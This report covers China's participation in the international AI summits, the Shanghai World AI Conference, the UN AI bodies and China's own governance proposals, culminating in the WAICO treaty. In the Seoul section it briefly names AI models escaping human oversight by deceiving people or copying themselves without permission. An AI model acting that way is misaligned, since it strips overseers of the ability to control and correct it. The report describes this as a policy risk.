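# China at the AI safety summits and its own plans for governing AI

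## What are the AI summits and the World AI Conference?

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence that governments have hosted in turn since November 2023. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England, and the next three were in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The World AI Conference (WAIC) is an annual trade fair and conference in Shanghai. It is older than the summits, and the Chinese government now combines it with a diplomatic meeting on AI governance. China attends the summits as one of many guests, but it hosts WAIC, where it has put forward its own plans, most recently for a treaty-based body called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A separate UN forum, open to every member state, first met in July 2026.

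### How a summit works

The summit series has no charter or treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a policy memo first issued in January 2025, explains that there is no agreed procedure for choosing the next host. A government volunteers to host, chooses the theme and invites the guests, so the guest list can change a great deal between meetings. Bletchley Park brought together 28 countries and the European Union. Paris, fifteen months later, drew participants from over 100 countries, according to Digital Watch's text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement covers only civilian uses of AI, as the earlier summits did.

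A summit's main product is a declaration, a joint political statement that is not legally binding. Officials negotiate most of it before the leaders arrive. This process is well documented for Paris because the EU's member states had to agree before the EU could endorse the text. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), dated 4 February, asked the member states to approve the statement as a non-binding instrument. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that voting closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour. The summit opened four days later.

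Endorsements can also continue after a summit closes. The New Delhi declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than expected, endorsed by 88 countries and international organisations, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The copy in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91. Governments can join much later, as New Zealand did when it signed up to the Bletchley text almost a year after the meeting.

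The AI summits have no permanent staff to check what governments do afterwards, and no body can penalise a government that does nothing. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, was more positive in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), where it described a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. The meetings do recur, but Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* that the series still ran on informal arrangements, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* gives this as an example of why civil society groups can only react to the series rather than plan for it.

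Some people favor keeping the summits informal, and the 2025 memo took their case seriously. A host that can shape the event around its own priorities will put its president or prime minister behind it, and that prestige helps negotiators win commitments from the other guests. Fixed rules might reduce this high-level attention, but without them each host can drop whatever the last one started.

### From safety to impact

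| Official name | Place and dates | Host | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet |
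| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi declaration |

The change in the summits' names reflects a change in subject. The Bletchley Park summit was about "frontier AI". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, along with some specialised systems that could do harm. Which models qualify changes over time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it by 2026. The declaration warns that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control.

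The Seoul summit kept that focus and worked on how countries would cooperate. Several governments had already set up AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU said they wanted to link such bodies in an international network. Its members would exchange information about what models can do and where they fail, and would monitor harms and safety incidents. By January 2025 the network included nine countries and the EU's AI Office. China was not a member, and the 2025 memo warned that a summit series relying heavily on the network might put off countries outside it.

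The Paris summit widened the agenda to subjects such as the future of work and culture, and the New Delhi summit widened it further. The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called "chakras", and most of them concern access to AI, skills and adoption. One covers security and trust, and it recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "frontier" or "risk".

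Much of this newer agenda is called capacity building, which means helping poorer countries get the training, computing power, data and models they need to use AI. The Bletchley Declaration had devoted one sentence to it. In China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026), John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association, put developing countries' needs in a rough order: digital infrastructure first, then the ability to regulate, then skills. Many countries are far from having the digital infrastructure. More than 150 have no major AI computing hub, according to ITU figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026).

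Opinions differ on whether the wider agenda is progress. It gives governments without an AI industry a reason to attend, but GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* argues that it also led to more overlap with other forums and little continuity. The paper argues that the summits should return mainly to advanced AI, in coordination with the safety institutes.

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its title, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", takes a middle course. The preparations show how freely the host can shape the summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss cabinet settled the theme, named Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate the work, and put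 the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The United Arab Emirates is to host the next summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

### The World AI Conference in Shanghai

Several national ministries and the Shanghai city government founded WAIC in 2018 to connect AI companies, researchers and developers, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. It had little or no diplomatic purpose at first. Companies still show products there, investors meet start-ups, and the city signs industrial projects.

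The diplomatic part dates from 2024, when the organisers first held the fair together with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance and included both in the event's official name. That year's event drew more than 300,000 people, nearly double the 2023 figure, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *World AI conference in Shanghai breaks records* (2024). Shine's *Record 300,000 visitors attend World AI Conference* (2024) reports that more than 500 companies exhibited on about 52,000 square metres.

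By 2026 the exhibition space had roughly doubled again. The event ran from 17 to 20 July, and China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) gives these totals:

- over 400,000 on-site visitors
- representatives of 102 countries and international organisations
- 1,117 companies with 4,486 exhibits
- 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases, up 25 percent on the year before

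The diplomatic meeting was smaller than the headline number suggests. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that about 80 countries and international organisations attended it, and counts 432 foreign speakers among 1,568 experts. All these figures come from the organisers or state media, and some make the event look larger or more successful than it was. "Intended purchases" are not sales, and Shine's report on 2024 gives attendance as visits, so a person who came on three days may well have been counted three times.

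The change is clearer from the rank of the speakers than from the size of the crowds. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, used the conference to propose WAICO. In 2026 President Xi Jinping gave the opening keynote, and the guests included the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. Chen Jie, a vice-mayor of Shanghai, called it China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI. WAIC is held in Shanghai every year, and the Chinese government always controls the programme and invitations, whereas the AI summits were started by other governments and move from country to country.

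### Declarations, resolutions and treaties

These forums produce different kinds of paper, and the differences matter for judging what any government has actually promised.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | What it obliges a state to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The governments that choose to endorse it | Nothing in law; breaking it costs reputation at most | New Delhi declaration, 2026 |
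| UN General Assembly resolution | The 193 UN member states, by vote or consensus | As a rule nothing, because it recommends; it can create new UN bodies and give them tasks | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Treaty creating an organisation | The states that join it | Carry out its terms, which usually include rules on membership, voting and money | Agreement establishing WAICO, 2026 |

Wording matters even in a non-binding text. In the New Delhi declaration, the endorsers mostly "take note of" the initiatives it lists, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without promising to support them. Signing a treaty usually signals only an intention to join it. The full obligations begin once the state has ratified the treaty under its own constitution and the treaty has entered into force. Until then, a signatory has to do little more than avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's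 purpose.

The order of events also differs. Countries normally create an organisation by treaty first, and its secretariat then convenes the meetings. The yearly UN climate conferences work this way, under a 1992 convention. The AI summits began as meetings without an institution, and the 2025 memo called any later move towards a permanent secretariat a "reverse" path. Starting with meetings is cheap and quick, but governments may face harder bargaining later if they want a lasting institution. China has taken the conventional route with WAICO.

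### The United Nations joins in

Most governments could not count on an invitation to the summits or membership in the wealthy countries' groups. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries outside the international AI governance initiatives that existed before the UN acted. In 2024, an advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended that the UN set up a policy forum and a scientific body. Member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact that September, and the General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 with resolution 79/325.

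The forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for two days a year alongside an existing event. Its format lets governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups exchange views but does not allow them to negotiate or draft treaties. The Assembly gave it no new money from the regular budget. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before WAIC opened. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. All 193 were entitled to attend, but a Swiss news agency report, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (La Télé, 2026), put attendance at several thousand people from more than 170 countries.

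Six months of consultations before the session drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This difference helps explain why the summit agenda changed as it did after more governments joined. It also means that any country offering training and infrastructure will find governments interested in its offer.

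The scientific body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, presented in Geneva, found that the United States holds roughly 75 percent, and China 15 percent, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying that doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the Dialogue is assured only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the UN track could prove even less permanent than the summits.

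### Who speaks for China

China has no single AI ministry, and the body that represents it abroad depends on the occasion. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles technical cooperation and research, and one of its vice-ministers led the delegation to Bletchley Park. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles the UN and treaties and publishes China's position papers. Major proposals come from senior leaders. Premier Li proposed WAICO in Shanghai, and President Xi then raised it at the 2025 summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

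Economic agencies also have a growing part in this. Tanner and colleagues list both ministries among the organisers of WAIC 2026, together with the education ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The planning agency released an action plan on AI cooperation at the conference. For the APEC meetings later that month, the industry ministry ran the ministers' session on digital policy and AI, and the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, ran a separate forum on AI. A statement from the president or premier sets the position all these agencies follow, whereas one from a single ministry may reflect little more than that ministry's own responsibilities.

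## What did China do and sign at each summit?

China sent government officials to all four summits. It endorsed the closing texts at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but none of the government texts from Seoul. Its lead delegate was a vice minister in 2023, a vice premier in 2025 and a vice minister again in 2026.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government's decision to invite China caused a dispute in the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, urging him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The Independent quoted her as saying that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions, and that no reasonable person expected it to honour anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said engaging with China "only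 makes us look weak".

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, replied that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while excluding a leading AI nation, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*. Sunak argued much the same in a speech the week before the summit. Truss's point about compliance would have been stronger against a treaty. The declaration was non-binding, so China had little to break and its signature proved little.

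China's delegate was Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. He spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November, on the same stage as the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group that also attended, summarises his speech. Wu called for stronger management of technological risks, continued human control of AI, and more representation for developing countries in AI governance. He referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi had announced two weeks earlier. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation also asked governments to give development and security equal importance, and offered to help build an international mechanism open to every country.

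Parts of the speech seemed aimed at the United States. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which lets others download and adapt them. He also said all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took this as a reference to US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). The timing supports his reading, because Washington had tightened the restrictions on 17 October.

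China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. The declaration's warning of catastrophic harm from frontier AI comes with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In the UK government's published text, the signatories agreed on a joint agenda with two parts:

- identifying AI safety risks of shared concern and building a scientific understanding of them
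- developing risk-based policies in their own countries, including ways to evaluate and test models

The signatories also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They said companies building unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe. China could sign without changing anything at home, because the declaration allows for approaches that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" and sets no tests, risk thresholds or deadlines for policy.

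#### The closed meeting on the second day

China did not appear at any public event on 2 November. Britain left it off the list of "like-minded" governments at that day's senior meeting, and Wu was missing from the group photograph. The next day his ministry said that he had attended, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also reports that Wu was in the closed meetings. So China probably attended at least part of the second day, and Britain chose not to publicise it. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Reuters noted that protocol may also have mattered, since Wu was junior to the other participants.

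China was not part of that day's main agreement on testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, none of them Chinese. The governments planned to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks before and after release, and to share results where they could safely. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution.

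It is less clear whether the others kept China out of this arrangement or China turned it down. Dowden's remark suggests that Britain wanted a smaller group of allies for some of the work. But Reuters described China as not agreeing to the proposal, and the Chinese ministry declined to explain why, which suggests that China had at least seen the text.

Sunak treated China's signature on the declaration as an answer to his critics. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, also thought the UK was right to invite China, and noted that Chinese leaders had since praised Bletchley repeatedly. Drexel thought it was a mistake to conclude that the United States and China were coming together on AI. The second day partly supports his view, because the practical work on testing went ahead without China even though it had agreed with the others on what the risks were.

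### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit opened with an online session for leaders on 21 May. According to The Korea Times (2024), the hosts invited the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and the heads of several international organisations, but not China. They did invite China to the ministers' meeting in Seoul the next day. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) says Britain had taken the same approach to invitations at Bletchley.

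China accepted an invitation to the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and is listed among the governments present in both the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and the *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Both lists give only countries, so they do not show who represented China or at what rank.

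At the ministers' meeting, 27 countries and the EU adopted a statement. Comparing the signatories with the two attendance lists shows that China was the only government present that did not sign. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed, so the statement had support outside the West.

The statement was as non-binding as the Bletchley Declaration, but much more specific about risk. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), governments described two capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous:

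- giving meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons
- escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission

The signatories planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which such risks become severe unless someone reduces them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also planned to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes and to develop common guidelines for testing. Neither the statement nor the Japanese ministry's report explains why China did not sign.

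China also did not sign the leaders' Seoul Declaration or the attached statement of intent on linking safety institutes. It therefore did not help create the international network that followed, and had not joined it by January 2025.

Chinese organisations outside government were more involved. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI were on the British list. According to Concordia AI, its head, Brian Tse, spoke during the ministers' session. Tencent also took part.

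#### The companies' commitments

Separately, 16 AI companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess their models' risks and when they might hold a model back. According to the UK government, in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough.

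Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three (MLex, 2025). Several of the country's best-known developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had not signed.

Many of these companies had by then signed a Chinese alternative. In December 2024, 17 firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and all three Seoul signatories, endorsed safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that these closely mirrored the Seoul text. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also found overlap on transparency and safety research, but said the Seoul version put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. This difference is important because a threshold defines when a company should stop. Both sets of commitments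 are voluntary, and neither binds the Chinese government.

### Paris, February 2025

China sent a much more senior delegate to Paris, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who attended as President Xi's "special representative". Zhang was also a member of the Politburo, the group of 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. Concordia AI saw his attendance as a significant step up from Bletchley, where China was represented by a vice minister. In his speech, Zhang called on governments to use AI for good, to protect security while pursuing development, and to improve global governance. He too referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative.

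At the Paris summit, China joined more than 60 signatories of the final statement, including the EU, India and Japan. The United States and Britain declined to sign, though both had adopted the ministers' statement at Seoul, which China had not.

Signing the two texts meant agreeing to very different things. The Paris statement mainly promoted the development of AI and treated safety and trust as conditions for benefiting from it. Concordia AI noted that the summit produced no concrete safety measures like those from Bletchley and Seoul. China's signature is therefore weak evidence that it had become more willing to accept limits on frontier AI, and the American and British refusals to sign do not show that China had overtaken the two countries on safety.

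#### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open-source models

The best-known Chinese contribution on safety in Paris came at a side event. On 10 February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio at a forum arranged by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. They discussed whether developers should release their models openly, a practice Wu had defended at Bletchley.

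Fu accepted that open-source models carry risks, but argued that openness helps people find and fix safety flaws quickly. She was more worried by the complete secrecy around some large companies' models. Bengio was concerned that bad actors could misuse an open model, but conceded that problems are easier to spot when outsiders can examine the system.

Fu and Bengio each recognised the other's main point but disagreed about how to weigh the benefits and risks of open models. Outsiders can find flaws in an open model, but its developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This makes Bengio's objection stronger as models become more capable of causing serious harm. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the source for this exchange, relies on Fu's own remarks and covers Bengio's in two sentences.

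#### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

At another side event, a group of Chinese institutions launched the Chinese AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries. Its eight founding members were:

- three universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
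- three state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two government-affiliated think tanks, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development

When asked in Paris why China had no safety institute of its own, Fu replied that China had set up this network with government support and that the network was equivalent to an institute. She said China had chosen a network so that the many ministries, institutions and companies already working on AI safety could all take part.

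The comparison is closer for diplomacy than for testing. Britain set up its institute inside government specifically to evaluate new models. CnAISDA is a coalition, and Concordia AI raised questions about its ability to test models, its role within China, and its relationship to government bodies. Chinese state media covered the launch widely, but no government representative had publicly endorsed the association when Concordia AI wrote in early 2025.

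CnAISDA's leaders are influential. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to Fu, to Xue, who advises China's cabinet, and to Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It traces the association back to a small group of Chinese scientists who began raising concerns about AI safety in the late 2010s, so CnAISDA was probably not simply invented for the summit. However, China did not become a member of the foreign institutes' network just because CnAISDA was called their counterpart.

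### New Delhi, February 2026

China went back to sending a vice minister for the New Delhi summit. Chen Jiachang of the science and technology ministry spoke at the plenary on 19 February, where he presented the Global AI Governance Initiative and described China's progress in AI. He also promised support for AI in developing countries and for carrying out a UN resolution on capacity building. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings* (2026) reproduces the ministry's account, which mentions AI's risks only in general terms, alongside its opportunities.

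*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that one participant found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", and notes that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. But the official record shows that officials from the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the Chinese embassy attended, and that Chen held talks with other delegations. Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua academic, had served as China's expert in one of the summit's working groups and commented on drafts of the final documents. Both accounts can be true, since few Chinese people may have been visible at such a large event while a small delegation did the diplomatic work, much of it before the summit opened.

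China and the United States both endorsed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). On safety, the endorsers recognised the importance of security and the development of a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The text is also positive about open-source AI applications and stresses affordable access to AI. Chinese delegates had raised these subjects since Bletchley, and the declaration included very little on them that China had not already said.

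Published counts of the endorsements differ because only some include international organisations and because the total rose after release. The 88 endorsements on the day of release, including China's, came from 86 countries and two organisations. The version published by Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives a total of 91, most likely because a few more governments or organisations signed up late.

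### The four summits compared

| Summit | China's lead delegate | What China did | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister | Signed the declaration; took no part in the testing agreement | Shared study of frontier risks and national policies to address them |
| Seoul, 2024 | Not named in the attendance lists | Attended the ministers' meeting; did not sign its statement | Thresholds for severe risks and cooperation on testing |
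| Paris, 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Signed; the United States and Britain did not | Mainly AI development, with safety and trust as conditions |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister | Endorsed, as did the United States | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and adoption |

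## What has China proposed in its own name?

China's own proposals began with a short statement of principles in October 2023, followed by a UN resolution, a declaration and a thirteen-point plan. They led to a treaty in July 2026, the only one of these documents that can legally bind a state.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023. The occasion was the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China issued the text alone and asked no other government to sign it. These are its main points:

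| Subject | China's position |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. Nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. |
| Right to develop AI | All countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. |
| Technological barriers | China opposes exclusive groups, technology monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries or disrupt the AI supply chain. |
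| Human control | Developers should keep AI under human control at all times and make it possible to review, monitor and trace. |
| Testing | Governments should promote a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk. |
| United Nations | Developing countries should have a greater say, and governments should discuss within the UN framework whether to set up an international institution to govern AI. |

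The point on barriers is about American export controls, though the text does not name the United States. "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual Chinese diplomatic term for sanctions and similar restrictions. Washington had imposed the first broad set of export controls in October 2022, well before China issued the text.

The sovereignty point protects governments more than their citizens, because a company offering a chatbot abroad would have to follow local law, including any censorship rules.

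Like the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed two weeks later, the Initiative supports safety testing and leaves the details to each country. It also covers military AI, which the summits left out, and asks all countries, "especially major countries", to develop and use it prudently and responsibly. However, it sets no limits on military systems and names no organization to carry out the civilian tests.

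### Two texts in July 2024

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. In March the Assembly had adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored, so the two governments were still backing each other's resolutions then.

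The resolution covered one part of the Initiative, help for developing countries, and the whole UN membership supported it. The Assembly urged governments to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries through training, shared knowledge and technical cooperation. The wording on trade was milder than China's own. The Assembly called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment rather than condemning coercive measures, and the United States could accept this without giving up its export controls. Like the March resolution, this one covers only non-military AI.

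Three days later WAIC issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. It has five parts, on development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life. Much of the safety part repeats the Initiative, including the call for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. The declaration added two practical ideas:

- countries and professional bodies would share their methods for testing, assessing and certifying AI systems
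- governments would consult the public about AI and teach people how to use it

The declaration also described the UN as the main channel for global AI governance. The conference issued it without a list of signatory governments, so the text does not show which of the countries represented in Shanghai agreed with it.

### The thirteen-point Action Plan, July 2025

The next WAIC produced a longer document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The text in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI as a possible "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks. The thirteen points give far more space to the benefits:

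| Main purpose | Points in the plan |
|---|---|
| Developing and spreading AI | Shared opportunities; innovation; use in industry; digital infrastructure; an open innovation ecosystem; data supply; use in the public sector; capacity building |
| Limiting harm | Energy and environmental effects; AI safety |
| Rules and institutions | Technical standards; the UN's Global Digital Compact; governance involving many kinds of participants |

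The plan's development points propose projects to carry out the Initiative's principles. The plan backs investment in clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity, with support for developing countries (the "Global South"). It promotes cross-border open-source communities, partly so that countries do not pay to duplicate each other's work. To build capacity, it suggests joint laboratories, training and shared datasets.

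Only one of the thirteen points deals mainly with safety. It repeats the call for testing based on levels of risk and adds several measures:

- ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies
- stronger data security when developers collect training data and build models
- more research on making AI explainable, transparent and secure
- systems for tracing AI services, to help prevent misuse

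Some safety measures appear under other headings. The plan proposes regular safety assessments of AI in the public sector, and its point on capacity-building suggests platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations. Mutual recognition could spare developers from repeating much the same test in every market. It would work only if the countries trusted each other's testers, and the plan does not explain how they would build that trust. The plan also does not propose thresholds for severe risks, which the Seoul signatories had agreed to propose.

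The plan also supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which UN members were still negotiating.

### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference's opening ceremony on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* lists three objectives. One was cooperation on innovation, in which the organisation would match countries that need AI with those that can supply it and remove barriers to the movement of talent, data and technology. The other two were to help developing countries build their own capacity and to have governments coordinate their rules and technical standards.

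Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said that the World AI Cooperation Organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China had not yet published a charter for it.

Xi took up the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. In June 2026, officials presenting a government white paper on global governance said China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

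Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, almost a year after Li's speech. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

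### What the founding agreement provides

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The foreign ministry's account also includes a phrase from the 2023 Initiative, "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which China has long used for the Belt and Road.

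SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO's two main bodies, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Membership is open to any state, and the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Companies and civil society groups are not listed as possible observers, although companies made their own commitments at the Seoul summit.

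WAICO has three priorities:

- build AI capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, so that developing countries benefit too
- match countries' needs with suppliers, support scientific and industrial cooperation, and encourage joint open-source projects
- support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals

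Training and matching were both in the 2025 proposal. The main change is that support for the UN has replaced the coordination of rules and standards. But the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. WAICO could therefore still write technical rules, even though its first priorities are training and technology.

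SESEC's summary, which draws on the text carried by Digital Watch, leaves out how the Council votes, who pays, what duties members take on, how a state can withdraw, and how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. These terms will decide who controls the organisation. The other members could overrule China by a simple majority vote, whereas a consensus rule would give every member, including China, a veto. Funding could matter just as much, because if contributions are voluntary, the Secretariat will depend on whichever governments choose to pay, most likely the host.

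WAICO's relationship with the UN also differs from what China first suggested. In 2023 China supported discussions within the UN framework about an institution to govern AI. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promises to support the UN, but Caixin Global (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system. Secretary-General Guterres still attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

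Xinhua's claim that WAICO is the world's first such organisation depends on the definition. Governments launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and later brought it into the OECD, an economic organisation of wealthy countries. That partnership has no founding treaty of its own, so WAICO may be the first that does.

### Xi's speech and pledges, July 2026

Xi opened WAIC the day after the signing and presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South. He also said China would improve its laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

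His promises to other countries were more specific:

- 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years
- centres for AI cooperation with regional groups of countries
- a weather-warning system for 30 countries

The training offer of 1,000 places a year is modest for its purpose. That is about eight per country if China divides them evenly among the 130 or so developing countries in the UN's Group of 77, which could help a ministry train a few specialists but would not give a country an AI workforce. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported 5,000 research projects instead of training places, which would be a far larger promise. "Research projects" is probably a mistranslation, since Chinese officials often use the same term for training courses and study seminars.

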